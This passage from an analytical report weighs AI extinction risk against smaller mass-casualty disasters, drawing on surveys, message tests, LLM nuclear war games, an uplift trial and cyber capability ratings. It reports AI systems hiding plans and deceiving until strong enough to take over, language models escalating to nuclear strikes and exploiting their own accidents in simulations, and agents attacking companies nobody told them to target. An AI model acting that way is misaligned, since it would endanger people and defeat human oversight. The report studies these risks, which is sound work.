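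Extinction and the lesser catastrophes account for equal shares of the expected deaths at a ratio of 11. If the lesser catastrophes kill a quarter of humanity instead of a tenth, the shares are equal at a ratio of 5, and the superforecasters' 2100 forecast then gives the lesser catastrophes slightly more than half of the expected deaths. The rows for 2100 also overstate how many people now alive would die in either case, since many will have died of something else by then. The overstatement is greater for extinction because the forecasters placed more of that risk late in the century.

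Disasters below the tournament's threshold add few expected deaths unless they are far larger than the minimum size set in the laws. On the 2026 panel, superforecasters gave a 70% chance by 2050 of an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If that event killed exactly 50 people, it would add 35 expected deaths. It would have to kill about 3.6 million people to match even the 2.5 million expected deaths from extinction in the last row.

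## Experiments on how people respond to extinction warnings

Warning people about extinction may affect them regardless of how likely extinction is. Critics of the 2023 statement claimed that such warnings draw attention away from the harms AI already causes. For about a year, both sides argued about this mostly without data. Researchers have since tested the claim. They have also studied how much worse people consider extinction than a smaller disaster, and which warnings make people want to act.

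### Does reading about extinction distract people?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, run between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

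Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much impact they would have. If extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms, those who read the warnings should rate those harms lower than the control group does.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect of the existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
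|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
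| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and some would look significant by luck.

Only one of the seven results on immediate harms suggests that existential warnings distract people from those harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats thought immediate harms would have less impact, but the result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. The third, larger experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction. The headlines also had little effect on views about extinction, since the shift of 0.28 points was only 7% of the range of the five-point scale. People in every group thought AI was more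 capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary, took the result as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Participants rated each danger separately, just after reading, so they could rate extinction as more worrying without rating another danger lower. The critics, however, were largely concerned with scarce resources, such as legislators' time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but don't settle questions about funding and regulatory attention. The immediate harms in the experiments were problems such as bias, misinformation and job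 losses, so the results don't show whether extinction warnings make people care less about an attack that kills thousands.

### Searches, grants and a summit

An observational analysis from late 2023 looked at what people and institutions did after that spring's extinction warnings, to see whether the warnings had distracted them from other AI issues. Google searches for well-known AI ethics researchers and organisations mostly held steady or increased. The analysis then used a simple statistical model to try to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems, rose by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. These estimates assume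 that nothing else drove both kinds of search, which is doubtful because a single news story can mention both topics.

Grants for work on AI's present harms did not fall. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. The best evidence that extinction warnings distracted from these harms was the British government's AI Safety Summit that month, where three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said other national and international bodies were better placed to handle bias and job losses.

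Neither the experiments nor this analysis measured how legislators or funders divide their effort. Survey participants don't allocate budgets or parliamentary time. The grants were real decisions, but nobody knows what the foundations would have given without the extinction statement, and some of the grants may have been a reaction to it. Foundations also take months to approve a grant, so a shift in priorities might not have shown up by the end of 2023. Answering the critics would require records of hearings, bills and grants over several years, and a comparison with places where extinction warnings got little attention.

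### How bad people consider extinction

Parfit thought the difference between near-extinction and extinction was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction, and he expected most people to disagree. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this prediction with catastrophes that kill 80% and 100% of humanity. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Most ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, and these participants then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% dying and extinction.

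Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, people would have a very long future without war, crime or depression unless everyone died.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
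|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Infertility | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | | |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

*Share who thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater one*

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect what would come afterwards. The results fit this explanation, though the effect of the infertility version in the American sample was not quite significant. The wonderful-future version also told participants that the survivors of the smaller catastrophe would recover fully. This set r to 1 and made V enormous in Parfit's comparison, and people's answers moved towards the one that follows from the arithmetic. Much of the public's disagreement with Parfit may therefore be about how the future will go rather than morality. But a quarter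 to a third still chose the first difference even when the future was wonderful, and participants may also have inferred from a reminder to think about the long term which answer the researchers wanted.

The last column comes from only 71 people, recruited through a newsletter and social media groups for people with such interests. Schubert and colleagues suggest that considering extinction uniquely bad may motivate people to work on preventing it. Joining these groups could also lead people to that view, since they probably come across Parfit's argument there.

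People can consider extinction terrible without thinking that preventing it should be society's top priority. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% to be the highest priority.

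Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Half first considered a danger that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. They said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority, then answered the same question about extinction. Thinking about the city first lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, so the comparison with a smaller disaster made extinction seem worse. But it had no significant effect on how participants would divide resources between extinction and issues such as healthcare.

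In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected value. The training did not change their priorities either, but it lowered their median estimate of the probability of extinction from 12% to 5%. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade the public with such calculations. However, the questions covered extinction from any cause, and the answers were not very stable. On the same scale, the untrained group leaned towards present issues, while the control group in the city experiment leaned slightly towards preventing extinction.

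### Which warnings make people want to act

Campaigners may care more about whether people will write to their representative than about what those people believe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about everyday harms are better at getting people to write. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

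Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, though they ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger without precedent. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI.

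This method ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still persuade many people. Each theme also had only three messages, so one could noticeably change the average. An unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and one badly written message could have done the same to existential risk. People may also choose a message in a survey without acting on it. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

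A British trial from March 2026 came closer to measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an online forum post, reports that the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on the resulting index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores are not percentages of people. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Extinction did badly in both countries, but the best theme differed, so a campaign that works in one may not work in the other.

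Trippenbach and colleagues want work on extinction to continue. They hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to independent audits, safety testing and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. They concede that it could instead lead to shallow measures such as age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about a pathogen or an AI takeover.

### Why some people reject the 2023 statement

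Days after the extinction statement came out, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled American adults about it. 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. In a follow-up with new respondents, 31% disagreed, and Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted their reasons. The most common, at 36%, was that other problems mattered more. Another 23% mentioned that AI would not cause extinction, and 22% that it was not yet a threat. Only 9% mentioned that people would stay in control of AI. (Some gave more than one reason.)

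Many of those who mentioned other problems objected to comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison was meant to show how serious the danger was, but it made the statement less believable to them. They might still have supported action on AI.

Replacing "extinction" with a milder word might win over some of the people who considered extinction implausible. They made up about 7% of everyone in the follow-up, so the gain would probably be small, and a milder statement might also lose supporters. Agreement can be far higher among people who choose to hear the argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people before and after a March 2026 Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 96% agreed after the event that the risk should be a global priority. This is only weak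 evidence of how the argument would affect people who would never have attended.

### Extinction compared with mass casualties

The American message test comes closest to comparing the two targets directly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, better than those about existential risk, and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an earlier study in which the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. Both results favour warnings about mass casualties, but the second may be due to the victim rather than the weapon. According to its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab had planned to include AI warfare among its harms, but warfare is a much broader subject than a biological weapons attack.

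Describing real events may persuade people more than the choice between warning of extinction and warning of mass casualties. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to conservative and liberal focus groups, who used dials to show their reactions. The first version cited warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that this version was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. The second version described the Hugging Face attack instead, and both groups then found catastrophic risks much more plausible. Engagious also changed other parts of the script and did not assign people at random, so the attack may not explain all of the difference. Still, the 2023 statement relied heavily on the authority of its signatories, and these groups responded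 better to an incident in which nobody died.

In the first round, participants supported six policies, including incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a national poll of 1,007 likely American voters conducted in June, also found support for safeguards. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* explains that voters compared required safeguards with either no regulation or a ban on more powerful systems. The safeguards were meant to keep AI from creating biological weapons or evading human control, and more voters chose them in all six comparisons. Supporters of these measures evidently don't need to persuade voters that AI could kill everyone.

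The wording may matter more for drastic measures. An experiment could give people the same proposal, such as a ban on superintelligence, and randomly vary whether its stated purpose is to prevent human extinction or an attack that kills thousands. Coleman and colleagues also call for comparisons between extinction and smaller catastrophes. If only the extinction version won majority support, campaigners for a ban would have good reason to keep using the word "extinction", even if it attracts fewer signatures to a general petition.

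## How smaller catastrophes could raise or lower the chance of extinction

A mass-casualty disaster could raise or lower the chance of extinction, though forecasts and surveys usually treat the two as separate outcomes. A war that killed 50 million people might leave governments too afraid of each other to develop AI carefully, or it might frighten them into cooperating. If either effect is large, even someone who cares only about extinction needs to consider smaller catastrophes.

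### Existential risk factors

Ord calls something an existential risk factor if it raises the probability of an existential catastrophe without being one itself. He took the idea from public health, where researchers can sort deaths by disease, such as cancer or heart attacks, but can also ask how many fewer people would die if nobody smoked. Similarly, we can list existential risks one by one (asteroids, pandemics, AI) or ask how far the total risk would fall if a shared cause disappeared.

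Ord's main example is war between great powers. He puts total existential risk at about one in six, and guesses that removing the danger of such a war for the rest of the century might remove as much as a tenth of that risk, or about 1.7 percentage points. This includes the risk from later catastrophes that the war could make more likely, so the war itself need not come close to killing everyone.

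The number of deaths in a disaster is a poor guide to how much it adds to the risk of extinction. An earthquake that kills 100,000 people may add almost nothing, while an attack that kills 60 could add a lot if it starts a war between nuclear powers.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that smaller harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. In this "accumulative" view, many lesser disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In the usual "decisive" view, the catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligence with the wrong goal seizes the world's resources.

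Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, governments spy on everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot, and disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with problems at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

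The story explains how a disaster might spread, but not why it would be permanent. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, but argues that the modern world is far more connected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as Covid-19 did. But most economies recovered from Covid-19 within a few years. Connections also let undamaged regions send help, and a collapse that left millions of people alive would be permanent only if they could never rebuild.

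Kasirzadeh wants researchers to give compounding social harms as much attention as superintelligence, and proposes a network of bodies that would watch for such compounding in each sector, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. The network would fill a gap, since the single-incident rule in California's law misses most of a gradual build-up. But Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how likely each route to catastrophe is, which makes equal attention harder to justify.

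### From a power cut to careless AI development

A more specific chain of events is easier to examine. One might go as follows:

1. Criminals use AI agents to shut down the power grid of a nuclear-armed country in winter. Hundreds of people die.
2. Investigators find code that a rival country's hackers have used before, and the government blames the rival. The criminals may have planted the code on purpose. Malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained false clues pointing to North Korea, though the American and British governments later blamed Russia.
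3. The government retaliates, and both countries put their forces on alert. Each mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to attack.
4. One side fears that it is about to lose its nuclear weapons, and uses some of them first. Tens of millions of people die.
5. The surviving governments spend their money and attention on food, rebuilding and rearmament. AI regulators lose their staff, and agreements between countries break down.
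6. Each government wants advanced AI before its enemies get it, so developers skip safety tests that would take months. One of them builds a system that nobody can control.

AI could also contribute more directly to the fourth step. *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* describes six ways AI systems could make escalation more likely when used in, around or against nuclear forces and their command systems.

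There is less evidence for the later steps in this chain of events. Hackers have caused power outages, and nuclear-armed countries have been through many crises, though none has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. There is no precedent for how governments would develop AI after a nuclear war.

A chain this long is also likely to end in nuclear war only if every step is very likely. Suppose there is an 80% chance of such an attack this century, a 25% chance that the victim wrongly blames a nuclear-armed rival, a 50% chance that this causes a military crisis, and a 50% chance that the crisis leads to nuclear war. Even with these generous figures, the chance of reaching nuclear war is only 5%. If each of the last three steps has a 10% chance instead, it falls to 0.08%. Other chains could lead to the same war, so the total chance of an AI-related nuclear war may be higher than the chance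 from any one of them.

### What the link could be worth

Suppose, for illustration, that such a catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening, and that the risk of extinction is 1% without it and 3% after it. The catastrophe would then add 2 percentage points to the risk of extinction if it happened, so its expected contribution is 5% × 2 = 0.1 points. The direct risk of 1%, which exists with or without the catastrophe, is ten times as large.

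| Chance of the catastrophe | Change in extinction risk if it happens | Contribution | Compared with a direct risk of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +2 points | +0.1 points | A tenth |
| 0.08% | +2 points | +0.0016 points | 1/625 |
| 50% | +2 points | +1 point | Equal |
| 5% | +20 points | +1 point | Equal |
| 5% | −0.5 points | −0.025 points | Offsets a fortieth of it |

The contribution depends equally on the figures in the first two columns, but the second is much less certain. Forecasters can compare the chance of a war with past wars, but nothing on record shows what a nuclear war would do to AI safety. An error of a factor of ten in either direction would not be surprising. Ord's guess for great-power war is about 17 times the contribution in the first row, though his guess covers wars with any cause and existential risks of every kind.

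Changing the estimate of direct extinction risk may affect the relative importance of smaller catastrophes less than it seems. If the chain of events ends with a system that nobody can control, someone who thinks AI is unlikely to cause extinction in normal times should also think it fairly unlikely after a war. Suppose a smaller catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening and would triple the extinction risk. It then adds a tenth as much risk as the direct path, whether the direct risk is 0.03% or 10%. To add as much as the direct path, it would have to multiply the risk by 21.

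The cost of reducing each risk also matters. Halving the chance of the catastrophe in the first row lowers the risk of extinction by 0.05 points, and so does cutting the direct risk by a twentieth. Someone who cares only about extinction should prefer to work on preventing the catastrophe if the money needed to halve its probability would cut the direct risk by less than a twentieth.

The link between smaller catastrophes and extinction matters even to people who count only those now alive. If a catastrophe would kill 100 million people, a 5% chance of it means 5 million expected deaths. The 0.1 percentage points it adds to extinction risk mean another 8.3 million, so the link more than doubles the expected deaths that preventing the catastrophe would avert. The direct risk of extinction still accounts for 83 million expected deaths.

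### Games between language models

Nobody can test the chain on real governments, but researchers have used language models to simulate the military part. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) gave models control of eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, a country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The same model played all eight countries in each game. They tested five models from three starting points (neutral, an invasion and a cyberattack), with ten games for each combination, or 150 in all.

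They also gave each country an escalation score, in which a peaceful step counted as −2, a violent one as 28 and a nuclear one as 60. The cyberattack games are the most relevant to the chain:

| Model | Nuclear share of actions, neutral start | Nuclear share, after a cyberattack | Average escalation score, neutral start | Average score, after a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 | 11.8 |
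| GPT-3.5 | 0.21% | 0.17% | 20.9 | 17.8 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.20% | 0.14% | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.1% | 6.7% | 19.1 | 17.6 |

Rivera and colleagues emphasise that all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, even from the neutral start. GPT-4-Base, which had no training to follow instructions or avoid harm, once justified a nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it." But starting with a cyberattack made little difference except for Llama-2-Chat, which escalated clearly more. This is only weak evidence against the chain, because the attacker was one of the eight countries and not a criminal group whose attack the victim might blame on someone else.

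These models are long out of date. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play out a simulated two-player nuclear crisis modelled loosely on the early Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both players announced an intention and then chose an action at the same time. The action did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

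At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, in 95% of the games (all but one). The players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one player made a nuclear threat or used a nuclear weapon, the other de-escalated only about a quarter of the time.

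GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between settings. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline.

Payne finds the lack of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", but his rules explain much of it. In each turn, the player who escalated further gained territory, and a player who gained enough territory won. Threats to destroy cities counted fully only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both players a reason to use one. Nuclear exchanges wore down the players' forces, but the scoring did not penalise civilian deaths. In one scenario, the players read that whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation", and in another that backing down would make their allies defect. A player trying to win under these rules would escalate often, regardless of what it would advise in a real crisis.

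The accident rule is the closest either set of games comes to misattribution, because the victim of an accident could not tell that it was an accident. Some models inferred that their own accidents made them look reckless and chose to exploit this. A misunderstanding could plausibly grow this way whatever the exact scoring, but 21 games are too few to estimate how often it would. The games with deadlines also used more desperate scenarios than the open-ended games, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in GPT-5.2 was due to time pressure and how much to the scenarios.

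### What the games say about real command systems

The games can't show how likely a real government is to use nuclear weapons. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike, and officers have to verify the order before crews carry it out. A language model in a game has no advisers, no family in the target area and nobody to persuade. Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. So his 95% figure can't replace the even odds of nuclear war in the chain above.

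The games are more relevant to AI models that advise officials. Governments are already exploring how to use AI to analyse intelligence and plan operations, and Rivera and colleagues worry that officials in a hurry could start following a model's recommendations with little thought. A model that treats a limited nuclear strike as an ordinary option could then do harm without any authority to launch one. Payne also cites an earlier study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

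A better test would give experienced officers the same crisis with and without a model's advice and compare their decisions. It would also have to include an attack of uncertain origin, because a crime turns into a conflict between states when one state wrongly blames another for it.

### How hard it would be to kill everyone

Even a full-scale nuclear war would probably not cause extinction directly. In 2025 a team at RAND, an American research organisation, published a report on whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, summarises the findings in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then looked for counterexamples in three areas:

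- **Nuclear weapons:** The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not reach everyone directly, irradiate all usable farmland or produce as much ash as the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.
- **Pathogens:** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of engineered pathogens could perhaps kill nearly everyone, but something would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.
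- **Climate:** Ordinary warming would leave some habitable places. A few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases, which factories can already make, would not.

The team concluded that causing human extinction would be possible but extremely difficult, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI system would need to aim for extinction, control the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help while hiding its plan, and keep running after society collapsed.

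In the chain above, almost all the added risk of extinction therefore has to come after the war, from careless AI development or some other later danger, and those steps have the least evidence. The RAND team did not study whether survivors would rebuild a good society, though, so its findings provide little evidence about permanent collapse or disempowerment.

The findings also do not show that extinction is unlikely once people have lost control of AI. A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply on an online forum, points out that a system that already ruled the world could make some people build weapons to use against the rest. It would also have no need to hurry. It would already control the weapons and factories, so whether everyone died would depend mostly on whether it wanted people dead and could manage without them. Vermeer accepts that someone might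 build an AI system with all four of the abilities his team identified, perhaps unintentionally.

### Disasters as warnings

A smaller catastrophe could also lower the risk of extinction by showing people what AI can do. Some forecasters expect disasters to lead to protective laws, and OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* argues that developers can learn from non-existential failures, for instance by catching an AI system trying to take over.

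But a disaster would lower the risk of extinction overall only if it led to a good response quite reliably. Suppose that a disaster leads either to better safeguards, which halve the risk, or to a reckless race, which triples it. The disaster then lowers the expected risk only if the chance of better safeguards is above 80%. The aftermath of the two world wars is not very encouraging. Governments founded the League of Nations after the first and the United Nations after the second, but a nuclear arms race began within a few years of the second war.

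Governments may also draw the wrong lesson from a warning. If a terrorist used a model to make a pathogen, legislators might require DNA screening but do nothing about misalignment. After a cyberattack, a government might speed up development of its own military AI. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* examines AI-caused pandemics, military applications and cyberattacks on infrastructure, and calls it quite plausible that no warning will lead to an adequate response.

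People may not agree that an event was a warning. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in 2023, the blogger Gwern wrote that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation" (quoted in a comment on *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*). Someone else can call the same event a minor, easily fixed bug. Harmless incidents are easier to dismiss this way than disasters. Nobody could call 100,000 deaths a minor bug, though people could still disagree about the cause.

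### No second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They think smaller disasters may neither lead to this outcome nor warn of it. An AI system clever enough to defeat humanity would not reveal itself with a clumsy attack that people could survive. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, states that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." Any clear disaster would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system.

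The underlying argument is that developers can safely test their methods of control only on systems too weak to take over. It adds that the first system strong enough to take over will differ from the tested ones in that crucial respect, and that if the methods fail on it, nobody will be able to correct them.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares this to the loss of the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that stopped communicating in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. A valve had probably leaked vapours into the fuel lines during the 11 months in space, causing the engine to explode when it restarted. Engineers couldn't bring the probe back to repair it. NASA successfully sent another a few years later, but a permanent loss of control over AI would leave no chance to try again.

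Christiano accepts that there may be one critical try, but he thinks people can learn a good deal about it from earlier trial and error. A comment on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes him as expecting experiments to provide a lot of feedback about what works. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* gives the moon landing as an example of people getting something difficult right the first time, after practising in similar enough but less dangerous conditions.

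They disagree, then, about how closely weaker systems resemble stronger ones. If deception, for example, develops gradually as systems improve, developers can study it early, and a smaller disaster may reveal a flaw in their methods. But if a system behaves well until it is strong enough to win, developers can learn little from its earlier behaviour. According to a review of the book in Lawfare, one question Yudkowsky and Soares leave open is what happens before the first superhuman system. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* argues that the assumption of no warning is weaker than it used to be, partly because AI systems have turned out to be very good at some tasks and poor at others. A system like that might attempt something harmful and fail.

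Yudkowsky and Soares's argument leaves the last step of the chain in place. A nuclear war might make governments more willing to build a superintelligence quickly, even if developers learned nothing from the war about controlling one. It might also destroy the chip factories and data centres that developers need, delaying superintelligence by decades. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore think that the war would lower the risk of extinction, even though it would kill tens of millions of people.

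## Trials and incidents: what AI systems have been shown to do

By the end of 2026, AI systems had broken into real companies that nobody had told them to attack, and two models had defeated a simulated network that British officials had expected to hold out much longer. None of this is known to have killed or injured anyone, but it is the most direct evidence of what current systems can do. People who disagree about which catastrophes to target also disagree about what this evidence means.

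### Novices in a laboratory

An uplift trial gives one group an AI model and another group only the tools they would have had anyway, then compares what the groups achieve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a working laboratory, which took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025.

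The team recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so the filters did not limit the help they could give.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, without any teaching. The tasks resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless virus. Only nine people completed the three core tasks, four with AI models (5.2% of that group) and five without (6.6%).

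The AI group looked slightly better on other measures. It had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. On the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.6 times.

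The trial is good evidence against an enormous effect from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence that they had no effect. The team had assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The benefit was small even though the models had done very well on written biology tests. Part of the reason may be that experts write the questions in those tests, while a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. On one task the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching.

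Developers also run trials, but the public ones provide less evidence. Before this trial, hands-on studies were rare, and the few that existed, including one by Anthropic in 2025, were short or had at most ten participants. Most other public studies tested whether people could plan an experiment or find information, but someone who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out.

### From a finished task to an attack

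Even the nine people who finished were far from able to carry out an attack. The organisers had supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, made some tasks easier than the real work, and let participants do each one separately. The trial did not test whether anyone could get equipment and a dangerous pathogen without attracting attention, complete the whole process, and then release the result in a way that harmed many people, as an attacker would have to.

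The effect of uplift also depends on the chance of success without AI. If one attempt in 1,000 would otherwise cause mass casualties, an uplift of 1.4 times raises that to 1.4 in 1,000. The effect could be larger if AI helps with several obstacles and the gains multiply. Five gains of 1.4 times, for example, would make success 5.4 times as likely. But the trial gives little support for this kind of compounding. Three such gains would multiply to 2.7 times, but the model's estimate for completing all three core tasks was 1.3 times, with an upper limit of about 2.4.

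The trial may also understate the danger. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because people will get better at using the models and the models will improve. The models in the trial are now well over a year old. A terrorist group might include a trained biologist and take more than eight weeks. Because the trial assigned people a task, it could not measure whether AI encourages more people to attempt an attack.

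### The first "Critical" rating

The evidence is much stronger for cyberattacks, because a model can do most of the work itself on a computer. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its upcoming model Astra. On 1 September it confirmed the rating, its first Critical rating for any model.

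A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. It might have seen some of the answers during training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws during the test. Experts then gave it a browser and an operating system that were both well protected, and it found previously unknown flaws in each and turned them into working attacks.

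One browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, so the rating required some judgment. Irregular, an outside security company, got less dramatic results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%. Neither model solved any at the highest level, "Elite".

### A simulated company network

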